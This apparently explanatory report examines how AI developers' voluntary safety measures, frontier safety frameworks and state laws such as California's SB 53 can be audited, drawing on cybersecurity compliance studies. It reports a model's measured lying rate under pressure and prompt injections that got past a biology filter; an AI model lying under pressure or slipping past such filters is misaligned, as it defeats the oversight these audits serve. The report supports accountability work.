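# Auditing the voluntary safety measures of AI developers

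## Voluntary safety measures and what it means to audit them

A voluntary safety measure is a policy, process or technical safeguard that an organization adopts without being required to by a law, regulation or binding standard. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability, have adopted many such measures, such as guarding their models against theft, filtering dangerous requests, testing models before release and inviting outside experts to test them too. People outside these companies mostly learn about the measures from the companies themselves, and an audit is meant to give them a more reliable basis for judgment than the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" to mean a methodical examination in which someone with the right expertise gathers evidence about what an organization does,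 builds, records and claims, to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets the standards that apply to it. The result of an audit is called assurance, which means justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves.

In May 2025, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a safeguard against the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (ASL-3 is the company's label for a stricter set of safeguards) describes "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Because the weight files are very large, a thief who has already broken in would need a long time to send them out, and the unusual traffic gives security systems a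 chance to block the transfer.

If the weights occupy S bytes and the cap is R bytes per second, stealing them by the capped route takes at least S/R seconds. The cap helps if this is longer than the company needs to notice and respond. As an invented example, stealing one terabyte would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the size of the weights nor the cap. The company called the controls preliminary and wrote that it expected to reach sufficiently low limits over time.

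To trust this safeguard, an outsider would need to see the cap, the names of the people who can lift it, a list of every route out of the environment, several months of traffic logs, and a record of how staff responded to alarms. Ideally, someone would also try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size. Anthropic could hardly publish most of this, because a thief could use it to keep the transfer just below the level that triggers the alarm, so someone has to examine it on the public's behalf.

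### Controls, baselines and safety frameworks

Auditors would call the bandwidth cap a control, meaning a specific policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk and that someone can check. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls in the same package. One requires two people to authorize any access to the weights, and another allows only approved programs to run on company machines. The company added classifiers to counter misuse, using separate models to monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also ran a bug bounty program that invited people to find ways around the classifiers.

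Testing a model before release and opening it to outside evaluators can also be voluntary measures. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then dealt with them.

Whether a measure counts as voluntary depends on what law, regulation and binding standards already require of the organization. Two-person authorization could be legally required in one country and optional in another, and a new statute can make a voluntary measure mandatory. An auditor therefore has to establish this baseline of requirements for a particular place and date before calling any measure voluntary.

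Many of these measures appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as corporate policies that outline a company's risk management practices and justify how those practices keep risk acceptable. A typical framework covers how the company identifies risks, the thresholds at which it must act, the safeguards it will then apply, the conditions for a pause, and who decides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, and more than half of these frameworks appeared that year. Legislators have since drawn on such frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the research centre GovAI. However, many of the measures in them were still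 voluntary when the international report came out.

### Evaluation, verification, compliance review and adequacy review

People use "audit" loosely for four activities that answer different questions. Grok 4.1, a model from the company xAI, can illustrate all four.

*Evaluating a model* means measuring what it can do or tends to do. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published with the model, reports results on MASK, a 1,000-question test of honesty under pressure. The tester records the model's response in a scenario that rewards lying, elicits its belief in a separate scenario, and compares the two. The lying rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. Grok 4.1's lying rate was 0.49 in the version that reasons before answering and 0.46 in the version that answers directly, compared with 0.43 for its predecessor, Grok 4. These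 results measure how the models behave under test conditions and don't show whether the company keeps its promises.

*Verifying a claim* means confirming whether a specific statement is true. The same model card shows why this is worth doing. xAI measures refusals with several thousand harmful prompts in six languages, but while testing Grok 4.1 it discovered that the results in previous model cards came from the English prompts alone. xAI disclosed this itself, though an outsider who reran the earlier tests might well have caught it sooner. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says that replication can reveal such errors in the original testing. Other claims are harder to verify. xAI also wrote that honesty training lowers the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies. That may be true, but the card gives no figure for the model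 without the training, and both published rates are higher than Grok 4's, so a reader can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

*A compliance review* compares a company's conduct with its own framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that independent outsiders do this, since even a company's board may not know whether staff follow the framework. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was below 50%. Both versions of Grok 4.1 meet that condition, one by a single percentage point, so a compliance reviewer would have to record a pass on it for both.

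*An adequacy review* examines whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are enough for the risk. The same limit does badly here. It permits a model that lies on almost half of the questions designed to pressure it, and it is so high that the rise from 0.43 to 0.49 triggered no response. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, goes further and argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger that an AI system pursues harmful aims its makers never intended.

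One can think that too harsh and still fail the limit. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive could make loss of control more likely, which is plausible, and it said that it planned to add further thresholds. But the passage that sets the limit offers no reason for choosing one half over, say, one fifth. An adequacy reviewer would have nothing to connect the number to the risk. (The company issued a newer framework, xAI (2026), in June 2026, so the example concerns the rules of 2025.)

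Conversely, a developer can fail a compliance review with a relatively honest model. If it promises a lying rate below 0.10 and its model's rate is 0.12, it fails, even though the model lies about a quarter as often as Grok 4.1. If compliance is all that anyone checks, a company does best by promising little. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that verifying a company's claim is worth little when the company claims only that it thought about safety before deployment. They want auditors to apply outside standards too, including informal best practice.

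That is sensible, though the outside standards are underdeveloped. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points to a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and for deciding which safeguards a given capability requires. A verdict on adequacy therefore depends more on the reviewer's judgment than a verdict on compliance needs to, and the reviewer has to state the criteria along with the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* publishes its full set of grading criteria with the frameworks' scores.

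Specialists also differ in how they use the word "audit." Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against a company's own rules, because "audit" suggests legal obligations and a more formal process. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for work that both verifies claims and judges practices against standards, and they rate the confidence it supports on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. The broader use fits voluntary measures better, because checking a company only against its own promises would not show whether it promised too little.

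### Design, implementation and operation

All of these reviews eventually examine individual controls, which can fail in different ways. A control may be poorly designed, so that it would not work even if everyone followed it. It may exist only on paper. Or staff may follow it for a few months and then stop. Auditors therefore assess design, implementation and operating effectiveness separately. Operating effectiveness means that the control ran as designed throughout a period, not only on the day of the audit.

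The bandwidth cap's design fails if the cap is high enough for all the weights to be copied out before anyone can respond. Its implementation fails if the company caps its main cluster but forgets the backup store. Its operation fails if an engineer raises the cap for a large data transfer in March and nobody lowers it again. An auditor who visits for one day in February finds nothing wrong, and one who visits in April finds the cap too high but needs the change log to learn for how long.

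A mock checklist by Homewood and colleagues shows how easily these questions can be confused. Its objective is that a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, remains accurate after release. It lists five controls for this objective, including two staff members who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after every release. Each control has a yes-or-no box for whether the company has implemented it. For the two monitors, the reader learns most of what matters from a yes. For the quarterly review, a yes could mean that a procedure requires the review, or that four reviews took place and somebody acted on them. Even if all five boxes were marked yes, the reader would not know whether the controls together keep the safety case accurate.

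xAI's refusal test is a real case of the gap between implementation and operation. The design covered six languages. The test existed, and the company ran it before releases. It ran in English only, and an auditor who had read the design and confirmed that there were results would have passed it.

A control can also run without interruption and still protect less than its owner hopes. Grok 4.1 has an input filter meant to block requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. In xAI's own tests, the filter missed 3 percent of direct biology requests, and 20 percent when testers added a prompt injection, which is text written to manipulate the system. Logs showing that the filter was on all year would look the same at either miss rate. An auditor can learn from documents what a safeguard against attackers is supposed to do, but someone has to attack it before anyone can say whether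 its design is good.

### Why voluntary measures are harder to audit

Someone outside the company usually writes the requirement for a mandated control, changing it takes a public procedure, and an inspector can often demand records. A voluntary control has none of these checks unless the company agrees to them.

The company writes the criteria, and it can write them so that nothing would count as a breach. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's 2025 policy that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic complies with that sentence whether or not it consults anyone. Numerical limits can also be ambiguous. Besides its limit on lying, xAI set a limit that its systems must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, but it is unclear whether this includes queries with a prompt injection. The filter's miss rate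 is below the limit without an injection and far above it with one, though the model itself may refuse what the filter lets through, so these figures don't establish whether xAI meets the limit. An auditor would have to ask xAI what it meant, and the company could then choose the interpretation it is judged by.

The company may also change the criteria. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. GovAI describes version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, as substantially updated. Anthropic published version 3.2 on 29 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. An auditor covering the twelve months to the end of June 2026 would have had to judge the company against at least three versions, depending on the date of each event. Revisions can tighten a framework as well as loosen it. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Long-Term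 Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, the power to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

A developer can also drop individual controls. In its full report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic reserved the right to change them, or to turn them off for a model that proves not to need them. This is reasonable, since an expensive safeguard does no good on a model that doesn't pose the risk it guards against. But it makes the auditor's work harder. The absence of a mandated control is normally a violation, while the absence of a voluntary one may be a lapse or a legitimate decision, and the auditor can tell which only if someone recorded the decision and the reasons for it.

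Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, approves of much the same arrangement, in which developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", with the developers judging what those times and depths are. xAI planned to review its own adherence to its framework, wrote that it "may" publish such information, and kept the right to redact it. Anthropic does include its own rules for external review in its framework, with sections on selecting reviewers and on their timing and access.

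Some of this secrecy is justified, as with the bandwidth cap. But readers cannot tell whether a favourable report reflects good controls or a limited view of them unless the auditor states what the company declined to show.

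## The gap between compliance and security in essential services

Electricity companies, hospitals and card processors have worked under mandatory security standards for years, and can face heavy fines or lose access to sensitive data if they don't meet them. Many also add voluntary measures, because an organization can meet its standard in full and still be vulnerable to attack. For example, auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the card industry's standard in September 2013, and Target had a massive data breach that November.

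That sequence alone doesn't establish what went wrong. The standard may have had a gap, the auditors may have missed something, or the company may have let its controls slip within two months. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for gaps in three US standards by asking what could still go wrong at an organization that followed the text perfectly and did nothing more.

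### Gaps in the text of a standard

Publication 1075 of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) protects federal tax information that government agencies hold. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organization that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) bind the operators of large power systems. One of them, CIP 007-6, covers routine system security such as patches, logs and passwords.

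Six researchers, with an average of 14 years of security experience, read Publication 1075 line by line. Each logged problems alone, and the group then kept only the problems everyone agreed on. Four of them then read CIP 007-6, and three read PCI DSS. To measure how well their independent findings agreed, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was about 0.8 for each standard, which researchers usually consider reliable.

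They found 148 problems and asked four outside experts to judge 49 of them.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | High or extremely high risk | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

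Just over half of the problems (76) were under-defined processes, where the standard requires a step but omits details that people need to carry it out securely. For instance, CIP 007-6 requires power companies to manage software patches but not to keep a test environment, so a faulty patch could go straight onto live equipment and cause an outage. Another 45 were data vulnerabilities, where following the standard could lead to a breach. Under Publication 1075, technicians may restore a backup after an attack without checking whether the backup is also infected. Another 24 problems were ambiguous wording, such as requiring a review after a "significant change" without defining the term. The remaining three were rules that nobody could enforce, including physical security requirements for people who work from home.

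Some rules did harm. Publication 1075 made passwords expire regularly, which encourages people to write the new ones down near their desks. Two sections of PCI DSS added audit checks only for companies that had a particular security control, so a company without the control faced fewer checks.

These counts describe versions of the standards from 2014 and 2016. The researchers read the standards strictly, assuming perfect compliance and ignoring companion documents. This reading is more realistic than it sounds, because all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists.

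The experts confirmed a problem if they had seen its consequences in practice, and called it plausible if they had not but thought it could occur elsewhere. Almost all the confirmations came from the tax and card standards. The electricity expert, who had helped write many of the CIP standards, confirmed only one of nine problems. He explained that other CIP documents protect the same systems, so he couldn't judge this one on its own. About half of the 49 problems the experts reviewed carried a high or extremely high risk, compared with about a fifth of all 148, so the share they confirmed can't be assumed to hold for the rest.

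Two of the three rejections were due to voluntary measures. The tax experts, who worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency, rejected one problem because the city encrypts entire tax records, and another because it collects personnel records from everywhere a job candidate has lived or worked. The city was safe on both points because it went beyond Publication 1075, which required neither practice. A certificate of compliance would not show whether another agency did the same.

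Gaps like these can last, partly because nobody has a clear way to report them. The researchers tried to reach the IRS nine times over three months and received only automated replies. They had more success with the card industry, whose drafting group expanded the next version of PCI DSS to cover the whole network, not just the part that holds card data.

### How audits shape security work

Organizations also adapt to the audit. A card-industry assessor told the researchers that companies often put off repairs and then assign one or two people to them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. The auditor then sees the company at its most secure and learns little about the rest of the year.

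*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had implemented, audited, drafted or advised on the electricity sector's CIP standards, which became mandatory in 2008. All 22 thought the standards important and said they gave the sector baseline security, but they had many complaints about how the standards work in practice.

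Sixteen participants said that detailed rules can become insecure if nobody updates them. One CIP rule requires passwords to have a minimum length and a mix of character types. A participant who had worked as both auditor and implementer said that security practice has since moved toward longer and simpler passphrases, which the standard doesn't allow. Another, who had drafted standards, said that a new standard can take two to four years to come into force.

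Fourteen participants described a zero-deficiency policy, under which a single missed patch can count as a violation. One pointed out that a utility that is 99.9 percent effective is still non-compliant. Proving compliance at that level takes a lot of evidence, and a consultant recalled a company that spent around 2,000 hours gathering it. Sixteen participants said that some utilities pull staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare for audits, and ten thought the effort exceeded its value to security. Sixteen also said that some auditors understood office computing but lacked essential knowledge of the equipment that runs a power system, so utilities spent part of the audit teaching them.

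Nineteen of the 22 interviewees had worked as implementers and eight as auditors. Implementers have to pass audits, so they have reasons to find them burdensome. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners struggle with, but they don't measure how much the audits weaken or improve security.

The regulator's findings suggest a similar gap, though. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, reported on its CIP audits for the 2025 fiscal year (FERC, 2025). Its staff found that most of the cybersecurity processes they examined met the mandatory requirements, but potential violations and security risks remained. They also recommended practices that the standards don't require.

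Fear of penalties can even discourage a company from looking for its own weaknesses. The electricity expert in *Compliance Cautions* explained that a company that takes extra precautions may discover violations it would otherwise have missed, and that NERC can fine it even if it reports them itself. In *The Effect of North American Electric Reliability Corporation Critical Infrastructure Protection Standards*, Ladendorff (2014) reported that one utility's compliance group cancelled a planned exercise because it might have revealed a weakness that the utility would have to report and could be fined for. Another interviewee said that some companies had split up their networks so that fewer rules applied. Ladendorff's interviewees still thought on the whole that the standards had made the grid more reliable.

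The cancelled exercise is a single account from more than a decade ago, but the incentive is easy to understand. Exercises, bug bounties and simulated attacks are meant to find faults, so under a zero-deficiency policy a cautious compliance department has more reason to drop them than any other voluntary measure.

### What organizations add and why

In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) asked 40 US security professionals 21 questions to learn what organizations add to their mandated standards and how those additions turn out. Twenty-two were managers, and half worked for organizations with more than 1,000 employees. The participants worked in government (14), information technology (11), education (7), healthcare (4), consumer services (3) and finance (1).

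Only ten participants thought that compliance adequately protected their organization from most threats; 23 thought it did not, and seven were unsure. Thirty-seven said their organizations used measures beyond what the standards required, including seven of the ten who considered compliance adequate. Participants most often mentioned sophisticated attackers, emerging threats and insiders as dangers that the standards did not cover.

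Survey participants could choose from a list of 18 measures and add others. They reported 300 uses of 23 distinct measures. The most common was multi-factor authentication (32 participants), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The next most common were endpoint detection and response (26), which is software that monitors individual computers for suspicious activity; periodic reviews of who has access to which accounts (21); and threat hunting (20), which is the search for intruders who have already got in.

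Twenty-one participants cited past security incidents as a reason for adopting a measure, although they weren't asked whether they had suffered any. One healthcare manager's organization, for example, adopted endpoint detection after a breach that its mandated antivirus software didn't prevent.

Some new measures had little to do with the incident that prompted them. Three participants said that adopting a measure showed the rest of the organization that the security team was putting resources into the problem. Sixteen relied heavily on outside experts or marketing, and five complained that executives chose measures without consulting technical staff. An auditor should ask which risk a measure addresses and why the organization chose it, because organizations may have adopted some measures more in response to pressure from management than to a threat.

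### How added measures fail

Thirty participants said their added measures had brought valuable results, but 11 described measures that gave reduced or no benefit because their organizations managed them badly.

One organization spent a six-figure sum on intrusion detection systems that it never took out of storage. Another reviewed account access less often than its own policy required. A third invited outsiders to report vulnerabilities but left the reports in a backlog. Separately, a participant complaining about executive decisions described endpoint software that worked on only a fraction of the company's computers.

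Each of these accounts comes from one participant, so they show how measures fail but not how often. An auditor can't rely on an inventory of measures, because all four organizations could truthfully have said that they had bought or adopted the measure. To find the faults, an auditor would have to ask for recent alerts from the intrusion detection systems, compare the dates of the access reviews with the policy, trace a few vulnerability reports to a repair, and count the computers that run the endpoint software.

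Other measures were outdated or produced information that nobody used. Thirteen participants warned that keeping measures relevant was difficult, and one said their organization's live training exercises were at least five years behind current threats. Ten said their organizations struggled to act on the information the measures produced.

Participants reported 46 measures that nobody had checked for compatibility with the mandated standard. Adding an unchecked safeguard could put an organization in violation. End-to-end encryption, for example, keeps messages private but may also stop the organization from collecting logs that its standard requires. Although the total was 300 measures, each of the 37 participants discussed at most five in detail, or no more than 185 altogether, so the 46 were at least about a quarter of those discussed.

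### Frequent assessment and satisfaction

For each measure they discussed, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well it had worked out and said how often their organization reassessed it, from daily to never. Stevens and colleagues compared the two answers with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Take any two measures in the same category. The pair is concordant if the measure that gets more frequent assessment also has the higher rating, and discordant if it has the lower one. Leaving ties aside,

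τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant pairs. Tau is 1 if frequency and satisfaction always rise together, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

The researchers had sorted the measures into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continually evolving defenses | Threat hunting, endpoint detection | 0.26 | 0.0137 |
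| Human-focused reviews | Access reviews, change control | 0.23 | 0.1148 |
| Training and exercises | Hands-on training, mentoring | 0.21 | 0.2002 |
| Passive defenses | Multi-factor authentication | 0.08 | 0.6057 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.26 would mean that about 63 percent of pairs were concordant and 37 percent discordant. That is a weak association, and it is statistically significant in only one of the four categories. Even there the evidence is fragile, because the researchers tested each category at a threshold of 0.05, and the result narrowly misses the 0.0125 threshold set by a common correction for four tests. Participants also rated several measures each, so the ratings are not fully independent.

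The direction of causation is also unclear. Frequent assessment may improve a measure, or teams may focus more on measures they already find useful. The result is consistent with the common-sense advice to check often, but it doesn't show how often.

Satisfaction ratings also do not show whether a measure improves security. Participants were happiest with passive defenses, which need little human attention and scored 4.35 out of 5 on average. In the other categories, the odds of a higher rating were 11 to 19 percent of the odds for passive defenses. People can like a tool that needs little attention whether or not it stops attackers. The survey neither tested the measures against attacks nor compared breaches before and after adoption.

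### How far to trust the survey

The participants volunteered, and people willing to spend half an hour answering questions about going beyond compliance probably care about it more than most. The figure of 37 out of 40 is therefore weak evidence of how common voluntary measures are. The survey is more useful as a list of what can happen to those measures.

Its coverage of essential services is also uneven. The only finance participant thought compliance was sufficient because the industry has so many standards, but one person can't represent a whole sector. No participant came from a power or water company, and only two reported working with the CIP standards. For electricity, Sahin and colleagues' interviews are a much better source.

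Participants mostly judged for themselves whether a measure was voluntary. The researchers checked many of the answers and thought nearly all were right, but some standards were too vague for them to tell. The most common standard, used by 33 participants, was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Cybersecurity Framework, which asks for authentication in proportion to risk. The researchers could not determine whether multi-factor authentication, the most common measure in the survey, goes beyond that. An auditor who tried to establish the baseline would face the same problem.

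Finally, the survey covered a single point in time, and measuring decay would take repeated observations, like those that recorded a fall in the share of companies sustaining PCI DSS compliance. Participants who used more than five measures also chose the five they most wanted to discuss, so they may well have passed over the ones their organizations had forgotten.

### What standards and auditors should ask for

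Stevens and colleagues don't propose to make every useful measure mandatory, because the standards would soon become unwieldy. They would let organizations choose their own additions but require them to document and manage whatever they choose. Organizations, and therefore auditors, would have to ensure that:

- a management program covers the added measures as a whole
- someone routinely monitors the measures and adjusts them where necessary
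- employees receive the training they need to understand and implement them
- the organization reports and remedies incidents that involve them.

These requirements fit the failures in the survey fairly well. A management program that tracked purchases through to deployment should have caught the intrusion detection systems left in storage, and routine monitoring should have caught the late access reviews. According to one participant, an organization had failed to train or equip its threat hunters properly, and training would have helped them. But an organization could satisfy all four requirements with a measure that doesn't work, unless the monitoring includes realistic attacks.

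The proposal could also discourage the measures it is meant to protect. If an auditor can penalize a company for managing a voluntary measure badly, the company can avoid the penalty by not adopting it. PCI DSS created this incentive with its extra checks for optional controls. Stevens and colleagues accept part of the trade-off and write that organizations could decide whether a measure is worth the cost of managing it properly. That is reasonable when the organization bears the risk itself, but less so when the measure protects patients or customers, who have no part in the decision.

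*Compliance Cautions* suggests giving organizations that exceed the minimum limited protection from future sanctions and letting them report their own problems with less fear of a fine. Fourteen participants in the study by Sahin and colleagues discussed longer intervals between audits as a reward for utilities that perform well. For voluntary measures, milder penalties look like the better option, because with longer intervals a neglected measure could go unnoticed for longer.

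### What carries over to AI developers

Companies in these studies buy products and don't install them, cover only part of what they meant to cover, fall behind schedule and ignore reports. These failures have little to do with any particular technology, and a frontier developer can make all of them. xAI's refusal test was designed to cover six languages but ran only in English, much like the endpoint software that worked on only a fraction of a company's computers. Vague wording is also a problem in both fields. An undefined "significant change" gives a company about as much discretion as Anthropic's statement that it "may" consult outside experts.

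AI developers probably also have an incentive to avoid finding faults. A developer whose framework makes a release depend on a test result has a commercial reason to prefer an easy test, even if no regulator would fine it for failing a hard one. If some auditors of power companies lack essential knowledge of power systems after years of mandatory audits, auditors who understand frontier AI development may be even harder to find.

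The comparison weakens because frontier developers have a much thinner mandated baseline for severe risks from their models. The organizations in the survey added their measures to extensive mandated standards, so if a card processor's threat hunting lapses, PCI DSS still requires hundreds of other controls. At a frontier developer, a voluntary safeguard may be the main protection against a particular danger, and a lapse could leave nothing in place. Conflicts between voluntary measures and mandated standards should be less of a worry for these developers, though, because they have fewer mandated rules.

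The thin baseline also makes the four requirements harder to introduce. Stevens and colleagues want to add them to standards that organizations must already follow, so that the same auditors could check both. Where no comparable standard covers a developer's safeguards, the developer would have to agree to the requirements, which would then be another voluntary measure to audit.

Learning from incidents is another practice that would work poorly for AI developers. Many participants' organizations added protection after a breach, which is tolerable when the damage is limited. The harm could be far greater if a developer discovered a missing safeguard only after someone had misused biological knowledge. Developers can instead commission a penetration test, which simulates an attack, before anyone is harmed. Three participants said that they were more likely to make improvements after such a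 test.

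## What the law requires of frontier developers and how it treats what goes further

An auditor's first step is to find out whether a measure is voluntary. Several recent laws complicate this for frontier developers by making a company write, publish and follow its own safety framework, so the auditor needs three labels. A measure is *required* if the law demands it regardless of what the company prefers. It is *required once published* if the law demands it only because the company put it in its framework. It is *purely voluntary* if the company could drop it without breaking a law or telling anyone.

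### Sorting measures under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. The copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenues, including affiliates', were above $500 million in the previous year.

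Some duties leave the company little choice. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must give the employees who manage these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

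A large developer must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, but the law lets the company decide what to say about each one. The topics include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of third parties to assess risks, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures its model weights, but doesn't mention limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, as Anthropic announced it would do in 2025. If a large developer promises such a limit in its framework, it has to keep the promise.

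| Measure at a large developer | Status in California | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a critical incident within 15 days | Required | The statute |
| A cap promised in the framework | Required once published | The framework in force on the relevant date |
| A cap announced only in a blog post | Purely voluntary | The company's public statement |
| A cap the company has never mentioned | Purely voluntary | Internal policy and outside standards |

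A frontier developer below the revenue threshold needs no framework, so the same cap would be purely voluntary there. A commitment's legal status also depends on its subject. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A promise to stop a chatbot from giving poor medical advice would normally fall outside this definition. If a company includes such a promise in its framework anyway, the promise's legal status is debatable, and the auditor should record it as uncertain.

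Developers may redact passages from their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. An auditor needs the unredacted text because a redacted passage may contain the promise being audited.

### How far a published framework binds its author

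In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. New York's RAISE Act creates almost the same duty from January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same verbs, "write, implement, comply with," and covers the same ten topics.

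A difference in wording between the California and New York laws could help auditors. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that New York also gives a new state office the power to make rules. The office may therefore be able to clarify what companies must write. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

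Neither state requires the framework to meet a minimum level of protection. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, it might have held xAI to its own limit of a 50 percent lying rate, but it would not have made xAI explain why that rate was acceptable. SB 53 does require developers to describe how they review the adequacy of their safeguards before deployment, though they are reviewing their own choices.

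Developers can also change their frameworks, but both states require them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or its justification, so a company can lawfully drop a safeguard that was binding a month earlier. The auditor needs to know when the company made each change internally, because the published version may be out of date for up to 30 days.

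These laws have still changed the legal status of many measures that companies first adopted voluntarily. California's legislature noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but found that some did not report consistently enough to protect the public.

### Who checks compliance

Outsiders have alleged breaches of published frameworks, but they see only part of what happens inside a company. Before Illinois passed its own law, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism to verify that developers follow their frameworks.

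California bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the Attorney General about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. This protection could expose a breach that staff have noticed, but it would be less useful for a fault that the company has overlooked, as xAI apparently overlooked the flaw in its English-only refusal test.

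An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the legislature dropped the requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a July hearing, lists several other California bills that lost similar requirements or had not yet passed. The analysis suggests that the main obstacle was uncertainty about who could audit and by what standards. It quotes a letter in which four industry associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent." Their complaint was plausible, though they had an interest in avoiding audits.

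In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

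According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the Illinois auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. In their report, they must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. They must also describe their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the report, and the company gives the public a high-level summary.

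The law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so these audits check compliance with measures that became binding on publication. The detailed assessment of internal controls may show whether the measures operate all year. But the law doesn't require auditors to judge whether the framework is good enough, and they may not examine purely voluntary measures outside it.

Two members of Congress released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft has no legal force, but it would go further than current law by requiring an audit every six months by a federally licensed organization. The auditor would assess whether the developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer complies with the act.

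### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write rules for designating "independent verification organizations," auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, included in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly leaves developers free not to use these auditors.

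The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California. The law, reproduced by the California news organization CalMatters in *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls "necessary for compliance with state law."

Under this definition, who may audit a measure can depend on whether the developer promised it in its framework. If the framework promises a cap on outgoing data, the cap is arguably necessary for compliance, since SB 53 requires the developer to keep that promise. An audit of the cap would then need a registered auditor. If the framework doesn't include the cap, anyone could audit it, and none of the law's standards for auditors and their reports would apply.

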